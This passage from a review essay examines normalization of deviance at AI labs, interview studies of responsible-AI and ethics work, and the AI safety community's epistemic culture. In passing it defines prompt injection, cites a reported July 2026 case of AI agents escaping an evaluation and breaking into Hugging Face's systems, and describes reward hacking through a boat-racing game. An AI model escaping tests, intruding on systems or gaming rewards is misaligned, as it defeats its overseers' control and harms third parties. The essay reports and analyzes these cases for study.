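They offer little evidence from inside the labs. For example, they write that the burden of proof has moved onto those who urge caution in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Of the four works they cite for this, three appeared in 2018 or earlier, before any lab had a chatbot to launch, so those three aren't evidence of who bears the burden of proof at launch meetings today. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which makes it plausible that AI companies are prone to it too. However, researchers tend to apply Vaughan's idea where something has already gone wrong, so such studies can't show how often organizations drift without an accident or correct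 themselves in time.

Johann Rehberger applies the idea more narrowly, which makes his version more convincing. According to Willison's December 2025 post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger looks at companies that treat the unreliable output of language models as dependable. The known flaw is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Each month without a damaging attack makes the flaw easier to accept. Much as with the O-rings, engineers know about a specific defect and keep operating because nothing terrible has happened yet.

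#### Tests and releases

Releasing an AI product is more like flying the space shuttle than testing a nuclear weapon. Livermore's designers exploded a device in a remote desert and soon knew whether it had worked, while the finished weapons went into storage. Each shuttle flight was a working mission that also provided data about the next one, and AI companies likewise learn from use. Since September 2023, a number of them have published protocols for testing models for severe risks before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such companies in its August 2025 version. But no set of tests covers everything that millions of users will try.

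NASA's engineers had the advantage that they could measure the same part after each flight and record how much had burned away. A new AI model may differ from the last one in ways that nobody has measured, so a clean record for the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. Barkett and colleagues admit that it is often unclear whether odd behavior in a model is a warning or just how the system works. They think this makes the danger greater, and they may be right, but it also makes their thesis harder to establish. The shuttle's designers had said in advance that hot gas should never reach the rings, so Vaughan could show that NASA had lowered a standard. The AI industry may never have had a settled standard, which is a different problem from drifting away from one.

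The paper also mentions the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a poor example of false assurance because the failure was conspicuous and OpenAI published a report on it in August. It would become a good example if labs began to treat such escapes as an expected consequence of testing and set an acceptable number per year.

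#### State secrets and company secrets

The US government sorts nuclear secrets into formal categories, gives people corresponding clearances, and can prosecute those who reveal them. A Livermore physicist knew that he could not discuss warhead design but could decide for himself whether to talk about his faith, marriage or nightmares. AI companies rely mainly on non-disclosure agreements, whose limits are often less clear. A company can also delete its papers, whereas a government may declassify its own after some decades.

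On the other hand, the AI industry discusses its dangers in public in a way that would have been unthinkable at Livermore. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Barkett and colleagues accept that the AI safety community is more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and they note that warning about AI is part of some labs' commercial identity. They argue that awareness doesn't help if the organization stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. Kunda's study gives the argument some support, because the engineers at Tech understood how the company managed them and its methods still worked on them.

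Some critics think that the labs aren't even trying. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts them with air traffic controllers, who take small surprises seriously because large accidents often begin as a chain of minor faults. In this account, AI companies see the warnings and carry on. That is closer to Vaughan's initial explanation than to her final one. The two explanations call for different remedies. If a company knowingly takes a bad risk, someone needs to stop it, but if the people involved can't see the risk, someone outside their circle needs to look at the evidence.

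#### Careers and turnover

Training at Livermore took years, and a designer earned his place over a series of tests. By contrast, Kneese writes that most technology workers stay with a company or in a role only briefly, and that even the industry's recent history is hard to get at. Turnover could speed up normalization, since a newcomer inherits this year's limit without knowing that it used to be zero. It could also slow normalization, because someone from another company may ask why anybody accepts a practice. Vaughan's case can't show which effect is stronger, because NASA kept written records of the reasoning for each flight, so precedents would have survived even if the people had left.

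Turnover also changes how newcomers come to share a group's beliefs. Gusterson's physicists acquired theirs slowly, on the job. A frontier lab can hire people who already worry about advanced AI and believe that a careful company should build it. Such a lab would need less of the persuasion that Kunda saw at Tech, and an ethnographer who studied only its training sessions would miss where the beliefs came from.

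#### The missing archive

The greatest difference for a researcher is that no official inquiry has opened an AI lab's files as the presidential commission opened NASA's. Barkett and colleagues recognize this as their most basic problem, since the full record of normalization exists only after the disaster it is supposed to predict. They say the evidence so far, such as departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies, is consistent with normalization but also with companies learning under difficult conditions.

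They suggest a way to tell learning from normalization. Researchers could collect every version of the labs' published safety policies, code whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and check what came before it. Changes that follow new safety findings would point to learning, and those that follow a competitor's launch would point to normalization. The idea is sensible, and researchers would need nobody's permission to try it. But competitors now launch models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a launch, and a company can give a safety reason for a change it made for commercial reasons. The study would also need the drafts and emails. Even with such documents, investigators in the NASA case misread the waivers, and Vaughan found the mistake only by going back to the transcripts.

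## What interviews found about obstacles to responsible AI work

Since 2019, people who do responsible AI work have told several research teams that their colleagues agree with them but still release products on schedule. Some researchers think companies never intended the work to change much, while others think the companies are changing slowly and unevenly, as ordinary organizations do.

### Two kinds of decoupling

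In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, a gap between an organization's formal policies and its practice. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of their work, organizations respond to outside pressure by adopting policies that make them look legitimate. A school principal, for example, can announce a better way of teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone uses it. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this gap from one between means and ends.

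An imaginary company sells software for ranking job applications and requires a fairness review before every release. If the product team is running late and someone marks the review as complete without running any tests, there is a gap between policy and practice. In a second scenario, an analyst does run the tests, finds that the software ranks women below equally qualified men, and files the report that the policy requires. The policy doesn't say who has to act on the report, so the product manager releases the software unchanged. This is a gap between means and ends, because the company has followed its policy but women applying for jobs are no better off.

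An auditor who asked for the test results would discover that a review had been skipped, but might find nothing wrong with a completed review that changed nothing. Bromley and Powell expected gaps between means and ends to be more common where outcomes are hard to measure and where staff champion a cause from outside the organization. They also thought the public had come to see ignoring a policy as a moral failure, which gives companies a reason to carry out their policies even if doing so achieves little. Fairness in AI fits this description well, and Ali and colleagues treat it as a prime candidate for a gap between means and ends.

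### The first studies

Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published one of the earliest studies, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, in 2019. They interviewed 35 practitioners on product teams and surveyed 267 about what would help them build fairer systems. Academic researchers had mostly worked on algorithms for correcting biased models, but many product teams wanted help earlier, with collecting and choosing data. Deng and colleagues list this study among several early ones in which teams looked for racial or gender bias only after someone outside the company had reported it. Holstein's team asked mainly about tools and learned less about who could delay a launch.

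In "Owning Ethics", also from 2019, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for ethics. They identified three beliefs common in these companies that hindered the ethics owners' work. Technological solutionism is the belief that almost any problem has a technical fix, which turns a dispute about fairness into a search for a better metric. People who believe in meritocracy tend to assume that talented engineers can work out the ethics for themselves. Market fundamentalism is the belief that a company can only do what the market rewards. None of these beliefs helps someone argue that a profitable product shouldn't exist. According to Deng and colleagues, the study also found that companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias.

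In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that responsible AI work had little support. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organizations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Many of the volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews.

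Most of these organizations acted only under outside pressure, usually after disastrous press coverage, and the interviewees learned to use that pressure. Some asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, found out about a problem. One took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. A few organizations had begun to review their systems before anything went wrong, but even there the reviews often depended on one determined employee.

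Rakova and colleagues called a practice "prevalent" when their interviewees mentioned it often, so the label doesn't indicate what share of companies followed it. The interviewees had worked for their organizations for an average of almost five and a half years, so they probably knew whom to contact about a problem. Newcomers might have found the work even harder. Some interviewees had left their organizations by October 2020, when the team submitted the paper. The researchers took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where participants recommended that people at several levels of an organization be able to veto a product. Later studies found that ethics staff rarely had this power.

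### Ethics entrepreneurs

The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly described friendly reactions from product teams. One, whom they call Kate, said that everyone was happy to help. But the ethics workers had little authority and depended on persuasion, which is why Ali and colleagues call them ethics entrepreneurs. The name comes from "institutional entrepreneur," a sociological term for someone who tries to establish a new practice in an organization without waiting for orders from above.

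They spent much of their working time persuading colleagues. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Dave, who worked in Trust and Safety, found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Ayesha had to ask engineers for help without becoming a nuisance. "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much," she said.

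The launch schedule was the main obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money needed to collect a new dataset, relabel an old one or run a fairness evaluation, and their superiors set launch dates with investors in mind. Product teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained the model, when it was too late to make the easiest changes. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if teams came earlier, and wondered why they didn't. One likely reason is that they weren't required to.

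Performance metrics made the problem worse. Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, a main figure such as revenue or monthly users, and judge staff by how much they add to it. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company whose business depended on user engagement. His job was to find evidence that some harm would cost the company more than slowing users down would, and he never saw any that was strong enough. The comparison was uneven because a rise in clicks shows up within days, while prevented harms can't be counted. Engineers who tried fairness tools also wanted a number to aim for and asked whether 80% or 85% was enough, but often there was no legal standard or agreed answer.

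Companies also reorganized their teams frequently. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried. A reorganization can undo a year's work for someone whose influence depends on personal relationships.

As a result, much of the risk fell on individuals. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company, and he left when he realized that he would have to be the whistleblower, without protection, if a problem appeared close to a launch. Sam said that loudly demanding more caution was risky because the process had no place for it. Ayesha, a Black woman, thought that the people most committed to the work were often those who had experienced discrimination, and that they therefore took more of the risks. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

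The team also interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, who had no ethics role. He said he had never needed the fairness team. Asked whether he had ever noticed an ethical problem around a launch, he said no, because the company was "well-managed" and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, or nobody may have told him about the criticism. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at big technology firms about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team at their company.

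The researchers had told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, so naturally they heard about barriers. The interviews can't show how often reviews succeeded, but they are much better evidence of how a concern goes unaddressed when everyone involved says they support it. A few participants did describe a firmer process, with a mandatory impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee to approve sensitive uses, and they mostly liked it.

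### Reviews without a veto

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, examined what happens once companies adopt such procedures. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. At the companies with the most developed procedures, product teams had to document their tests and pass a responsible AI review as well as reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Ethics staff worked with product teams on new requirements, some of which products had to meet before release, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to point out possible cherry-picking.

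But a scientist at one company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures was brought in to help with a major launch three months away and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had the kind of formal process that Ali and colleagues' participants wanted, but the process gave the scientist no say over the release.

Ethics staff found it much easier to measure problems than to get them fixed. One team got a fairness metric added to its company's system for A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product on real users. One participant said that getting the metric included was one thing and "having people take action on it is another". Measuring a problem takes a product team little effort, but fixing it may delay the launch or weaken a feature. Outside auditors face the same difficulty. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Sasha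 Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organization didn't carry out.

Several ethics workers thought the product manager should have the final say, since someone also has to consider what a model costs and whether it is useful. This view is reasonable, and it means that ethics workers don't always resent lacking a veto. But it leaves the decision with someone whose goals, usually set for a few weeks or months at a time, favor shipping.

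To get results, ethics workers presented their concerns as matters of legal compliance, product quality or crisis prevention. Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Concerns that fit none of these descriptions rarely get priority. Several of Ali and colleagues' participants, for instance, had encountered cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, which is hard to present as quality control.

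The study shows the limits of ethics workers' influence more clearly than the reasons for them, because participants often admitted they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. Their jobs were also insecure. Companies laid off several of them before the study began or after their interviews, and one participant said that powerful people could wipe out a team's work "overnight".

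### Engineers and their employers

Engineers without ethics duties may also worry about what they are building. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had faced at work and what they had done about them. The participants worked on five continents and in many kinds of organization. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses to whether their industry should exist at all. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what the engineers could do, and many could not resolve the problems they found. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also cite later work by Widder's group showing that some members of a development team have much more freedom to criticize than others.

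These findings cast doubt on the popular remedy of training engineers to notice ethical problems. An engineer who is already worried about a surveillance contract needs a way to refuse or change the work. But training can still help with technical questions. For example, an engineer may suspect that a lending model is unfair to women but not know how to test for this, and may try to fix it by deleting the column that records sex. That often fails because other data, such as occupation, can reveal much of the same information.

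For a 2021 article on "soft resistance", Richmond Wong interviewed user experience (UX) professionals at large American technology companies and observed their meetups. UX professionals study how people use a product and help to design it. Those he studied tried to change their employers' values from within by arguing in terms their employers already accepted. Ahlawat and colleagues give an example from research on UX work, in which staff argue for the needs of a neglected group by describing it as an untapped market. Kate's offer to help engineers make a better product is a similar tactic. Such tactics can win improvements, but an argument from market size is weak when the group is small or poor.

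### Passing responsibility along the supply chain

Engineers may also sincerely believe that a problem belongs to another company. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Engineers usually build systems from components made by others, and their own work may become a component of another system. Many of those interviewed felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were for whoever came before or after them in the chain to answer.

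The imaginary hiring software shows how this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the company built it on a language model from a large lab and sold it to a supermarket chain. A rejected applicant complains that it gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, many of whom are mothers. The supermarket's managers know who applied but not how the software scored them, and they reply that they bought a product that had passed a fairness review. The software company's analyst can see the scores but not which applicants are women, because the supermarket won't share that information. She asks the lab whether its model might have learned to penalize career gaps. The lab's engineers know how they trained the model but have never seen the applications, so they advise her to test it on her own data. She doesn't have the data to do that, so the applicant still has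 no explanation, even though everyone involved has a fair point.

Practitioners have reported every part of this problem. According to Deng and colleagues, those who develop general models may lack data from real use, those who build on the models know little about how they were designed, and the sensitive data needed to audit a system for bias may belong to a separate organization. Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which nobody in the chain can see. Such chains are now normal because many products run on another company's model, but few of the 161 studies in the review look at them. The chains also limit what a single company's ethics team can achieve, because even if the analyst had the power to stop a release, she couldn't run the test she would need to decide whether to stop it.

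### What wins support inside companies

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies between July and September 2023. They asked what had led the companies to give responsible AI more priority. All the practitioners had some knowledge of how their company made these decisions or some control over them. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and several kept examples of other companies' failures to use in meetings. The researchers also list regulation, how a company is funded, its commercial interests, its culture and people, and how much effort the work takes.

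In some of these interviews, commercial pressure favoured responsible AI. A participant at a bank said customers who had lost trust in it would be slow to come back. Another, at a small hiring company, said the company could not win customers in underserved communities or among small firms if they thought its systems were biased. Companies that couldn't afford to train very large models saw responsibility as a way to stand out. These accounts weaken the claim that profit always works against ethics, although commercial pressure only helps when customers can tell which companies are more responsible.

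Fear of publicity also kept one participant's company quiet about its responsible AI work, because journalists might criticize whatever it claimed. Greater attention to AI's harms did not always bring more resources for responsible AI work. Most participants said that generative AI had made people more aware of the harms AI could do, but in many companies interest in building with it grew faster than concern about those harms.

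The most favourable evidence comes from Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*. Between June 2021 and March 2022, they interviewed 30 employees of five British technology companies: a large internet provider, two large software companies, a digital services firm and a small recruitment start-up. They distinguish between the values a company puts on its website and those that actually guide its decisions. Participants said the latter had shaped how people behaved at work.

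The researchers asked different questions from those in the American studies, which may help explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. Maile and colleagues set out to learn which virtues mattered most for ethical leadership and which practices encouraged or limited them, and became interested in company values only while analyzing the interviews. People asked about virtues will probably remember times when someone behaved well, just as people asked about barriers remember being blocked. Maile and colleagues also arranged access through human resources staff or senior directors, which tends to favour calmer workplaces. Their participants worked in digital technology generally, which includes much work unrelated to AI.

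The study still deserves some weight because its participants ranged from junior staff to senior directors. The American studies relied heavily on ethics specialists, who mostly meet a product team when there is a problem to discuss and may never be called when engineers settle a question properly among themselves. But the paper's conclusions rest on employees' accounts of their own workplaces, which don't establish that the companies' products treated anyone more fairly.

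### What has changed since 2019

Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously, regardless of their own experience of responsible AI work. Because both rounds involved the same people, a change in the sample can't explain the shift. The news could have influenced their answers, though, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by 2023 almost anyone in the industry would have heard arguments about the dangers of AI.

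Deng and colleagues find the same trend across their 161 papers. In studies published from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't seen fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed that their work raised no ethical issues. Since 2023, practitioners have generally been able to explain why such issues matter. Companies have created specialist jobs, including responsible AI engineers and policy analysts. Some developers now test for fairness routinely, and at some companies good documentation counts toward performance targets. Some of this change may reflect whom researchers can now recruit. In 2024 they could look for people with "responsible AI" in their job title, but few such people existed in 2019.

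Laws and local traditions explain part of the difference between places. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and many attributed this to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One study of German practitioners also cited the country's tradition of works councils, which represent employees inside a company. Companies sometimes hired staff and wrote policies in anticipation of a law. Practitioners don't have to rely on personal charm to make their case when they can say that a regulator will ask about an issue.

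More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 report weak support from their organizations. In a 2023 study, people ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each measured, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Responsible AI teams remained understaffed, and many people worked beyond their official roles until they burned out. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies finding time for responsible AI work. A few companies set up review boards, but these often lacked clear authority.

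These totals count papers, not companies, but they still show that the same complaints persisted. Practitioners were still complaining about launch pressure in studies from 2024 and 2025. If ignorance had been the main obstacle in 2019, those complaints should have faded as awareness grew. The review is much weaker evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. Most of its papers deal with older kinds of machine learning, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that researchers still need to study.

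### Ethics washing or partial change

The journalist Khari Johnson defined ethics washing in 2019 as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". By this definition, ethics washing is a form of deception. Decoupling doesn't require deception, because a policy can fail even if everyone involved believes in it. When a policy achieves little, critics sometimes conclude too quickly that the company never meant it.

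Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed people about anti-trafficking systems. Many of them had strong ethical commitments. Some of their concerns led to changes in a system, while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped, depending on what their profession and organization treated as a problem. If concerns are dropped even among people who share the aim of stopping trafficking, a dropped concern at a large technology company isn't enough to show bad faith. The comparison is imperfect because some interviewees worked for commercial firms and faced commercial pressures too.

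Deng and colleagues also cite direct evidence of ethics washing. In two studies, one from 2019 and one from 2024, organizations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the harm itself. Other organizations applied ethical practices only where these suited the business. A company that advertises its ethics team while telling the team that its findings don't matter is exaggerating its commitment, even if the team's members are sincere.

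But ethics washing can't explain everything that practitioners describe. A company that hides its responsible AI work from journalists is not doing it for publicity, and reviewers who get a product changed before release have had some effect, however modest. Ali and colleagues also reject ethics washing as too simple an explanation, because ethics workers did get some of their proposals adopted. The interviews suggest partial institutional change across the industry, with ethics washing at some companies and in some of their public claims. They don't show how common ethics washing is, because ethics workers can describe their lack of authority but usually weren't present when executives decided to create their jobs, and may not know the executives' motives.

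The growth in formal roles is weak evidence on either side. Deng and colleagues cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. The laws were vague, so employers set up personnel offices and complaint procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good conduct even where little had changed for workers. Ari Waldman later found something similar in corporate privacy work. A responsible AI department could also change little in practice, while interviews with its staff might still record rising awareness, better documents and more job titles. The number of launches its reviews had changed, delayed or stopped would be a better measure, but none of these interview studies had access to such a count.

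## Studies of the AI safety community

The ethics staff in those interviews dealt mostly with colleagues at one employer. Many people who worry about severe risks from advanced AI also belong to a community that spans companies, charities, universities and governments. They find jobs through it, apply to its funders and publish on its web forums. Researchers who study this community want to know how its members collectively decide what to believe, as well as what they do at work.

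### What an epistemic culture is

An epistemic culture is the set of practices through which a field produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term with *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), which compares particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in huge collaborations and put great effort into understanding the errors of their detectors, because a signal meant little otherwise. A physicist who ignored an unexplained error would have lost her colleagues' trust. The biologists worked mostly at their own benches. When an experiment failed, they often changed the procedure and tried again without finding the cause, since a long search for it might have wasted their time.

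An ideology is a set of beliefs about how the world works and how it should be. People who disagree about such beliefs can still share an epistemic culture, a way of forming and expressing beliefs. For example, two members of an AI safety forum might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and 60%, but both think a percentage is a sensible way to express the danger and expect to revise theirs when they hear a good argument. Someone who feared human extinction just as much but thought such percentages worthless would not share that culture.

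A company's culture differs from the AI safety community's because a company has managers. At "Tech", the company Kunda studied, managers tried to shape how engineers felt about the firm and could also promote or dismiss them. Nobody runs the AI safety community in that way, although its largest funders have some of the same influence.

In *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, Kruse and Silvast aim to extend Knorr Cetina's concept of epistemic cultures with an account of how different cultures cooperate. (Their "alignment work" is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.) Such an account is useful here because claims about AI risk often pass from a forum to a newspaper or a ministry, where people have different standards of evidence.

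### Ahmed and colleagues on how the community works

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton applied the idea to AI safety in "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". These groups share an interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time; longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future when deciding what to do now; and existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Two of the colleagues, Archana Ahlawat and Amy Winecoff, also interviewed company ethics staff for *Minimum Viable Ethics*.

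The paper dates the community's growth from the early 2000s. In an interview on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed described how philosophy students in England founded effective altruism and urged people to take well-paid jobs and give much of the money away. Recruits came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They tended to read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

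In 2022 the AI safety community suddenly had far more money. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to many of the community's organizations before his exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed recalls knowing people in the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, when it was close-knit but marginal. She wanted to see what effect the money would have. She asked her co-authors why the study would still matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew instead.

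The paper describes four ways in which the community recruits people and produces knowledge.

#### Career advice and web forums

80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs, including some at AI companies. Ahmed told Overthink that it used to present AI safety as more neglected than AI ethics, which she thinks is no longer true because of funding for AI safety. Its choice of whom to feature may also affect which careers have prestige. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such features favor researchers over people who start organizations.

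Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rational thinking. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and some users' votes on posts count more than others'. The related AI Alignment Forum is more selective. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applicants must win "significant trust" from existing members, and that a job in AI alignment isn't enough. These rules keep out a lot of poor writing, but they also give established members more say over which newcomers get read.

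#### Forecasting

Members of the AI safety community often estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. In a talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where users' predicted date for "weakly general AI" had moved up to 2030 after several new research papers came out that spring. Such forecasts let people with different intuitions compare them, and later events can show who was right. They are also easy to repeat, but a policymaker may remember the year and forget the detailed definition behind it, which in this case required a system to do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game.

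#### Research papers

Roytburg and Miller credit the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical worries into a technical program. The paper set out five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Gates's talk gives the well-known example of a boat in a racing game that designers rewarded for points, and which went in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Members of the AI safety community post research to forums without peer review, and others build on it within days or weeks.

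#### Prize competitions

A prize attracts people who don't yet belong to the community, but the organizer still chooses the question and the judges. In September 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for essays that substantially changed its probability estimates about AI. The offer deserves some credit, since few funders pay to be corrected. But a critic who thought that nobody could sensibly estimate such probabilities would have found it hard to enter.

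### Reading documents or doing fieldwork

Later authors have called this study an ethnography, and UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* describes its first author as "a careful ethnographer". The label can mislead readers about the evidence, because the paper's abstract and introduction describe an analysis of the four mechanisms as "sites" and don't mention interviews or time spent in workplaces. All four mechanisms leave a public record.

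Ahmed has interviewed members of the community and told Overthink that most were "very earnest" and that not all identified as effective altruists. She also described a separate study in which the team asked people what it means to work on alignment. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, lists two collaborations, one on the epistemic culture and one on the work of alignment researchers. The interviews seem to belong mainly to the second collaboration.

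"Field-building" is best read as a study of public material by people who also knew some of the community. The description "digital ethnography" may fit in the sense some researchers use it, to mean long immersion in online forums. Researchers can use a forum to see how members argue in public, but they can't watch a grant committee choose between two applicants there, and this limitation matters a good deal for the paper's argument about money.

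### How networks could give claims authority

The argument is that close ties and shared funding affect which claims people treat as knowledge. Suppose a student posts an argument on a forum that AI models will learn to hide their goals. A few respected members upvote it, so more people read it. One of them invites her to a training program, where she turns the post into a paper. When she applies for a grant, the funder asks that member for an opinion. A policy fellow with the same funder then quotes the paper to a legislator. Everyone has acted honestly, but the legislator sees approval from a forum, a training program, a funder and a policy expert, and may not realize how much these judgments depend on one another.

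There is evidence of such connections. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and people working on advanced AI. Transformer also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that philanthropic money also places journalists in major newsrooms.

The connections may also influence what researchers study. Many newcomers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributing the field's popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that some of the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods.

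Ahmed and colleagues map the channels through which influence could travel, which is a necessary first step, but they don't measure how much the money changes what people conclude. Ahmed told Hendrix that some Future Fund grants let computer science professors skip a semester's teaching, and that the professors thought of the money as just another grant. Researchers would need a comparison to measure the effect. They could show forum members the same argument under a well-known name and an unknown one, or track what happens to applicants who disagree with the funder.

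Their paper also appeared in a special issue whose contributors formed their own network. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had sometimes complained that a paper generalized too much about people. Metcalf saw such complaints as pressure not to criticize the powerful, which they may sometimes have been. But reviewers who share an author's opponents are less likely to notice when the author treats those opponents unfairly.

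### Replies from the community

Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, and the post received three short comments. One reader found the text hard to read and couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and a third person suggested better formatting. Nobody discussed the evidence. Community members have said much more about insularity in general.

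One defense of bypassing academic publishing is that AI moves too fast for it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years". This is a good reason to publish before peer review, as most machine learning researchers now do, but a weaker reason for not getting outside criticism at all. David Krueger, an AI professor who is also part of the AI safety community, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding academic venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. The third reason, the only one related to time, was that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it.

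Members can also point out that universities ignored them. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe", and government agencies had little interest in funding it. The community therefore had to find its own money and build its own institutions. This argument explains the community's origins well, but it has become less persuasive as computer science departments have taken an interest and students have started competing for places.

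The history of a belief doesn't show whether it is true, and a community that relied on one donor could be right about AI. But the history does affect how much weight an outsider should give to agreement among safety researchers. If twenty researchers reached the same view separately, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if they all learned it in the same training program.

Some insiders accept much of the criticism. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom*, written by a technical safety researcher who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, argues that effective altruists hold mistaken views about peer review and about their own forum's value for finding the truth. *The Seeker's Game* describes a member, Adrian, who develops his ideas through stories and free association, then rewrites them with citations so they look acceptable on LessWrong. If others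 do the same, anyone who studies only the finished posts will overestimate how uniformly members reason.

### Interviews by people close to the community

People who shared the community's concerns ran two interview projects. For one of them, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, set out to learn what mainstream AI researchers thought of those concerns. Gates sent unsolicited emails to people with papers at two large machine learning conferences in 2021 and held Zoom interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with those who agreed. About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and about 39% of AI alignment, though some of those who had heard of alignment could not have defined it.

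Gates also presented the argument that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and asked the researchers to respond. Their answers show more clearly than a survey would which steps of the argument people resist. But interviewees may be polite to someone who obviously finds the argument important. Gates recommended the first 23 minutes of the Stanford talk as an introduction to send to newcomers, so the research and the outreach overlapped. Researchers who answer a stranger's email about the future of AI are also probably more curious about it than their colleagues. The talk dates from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, so its figures on who had heard of these ideas are now only of historical interest.

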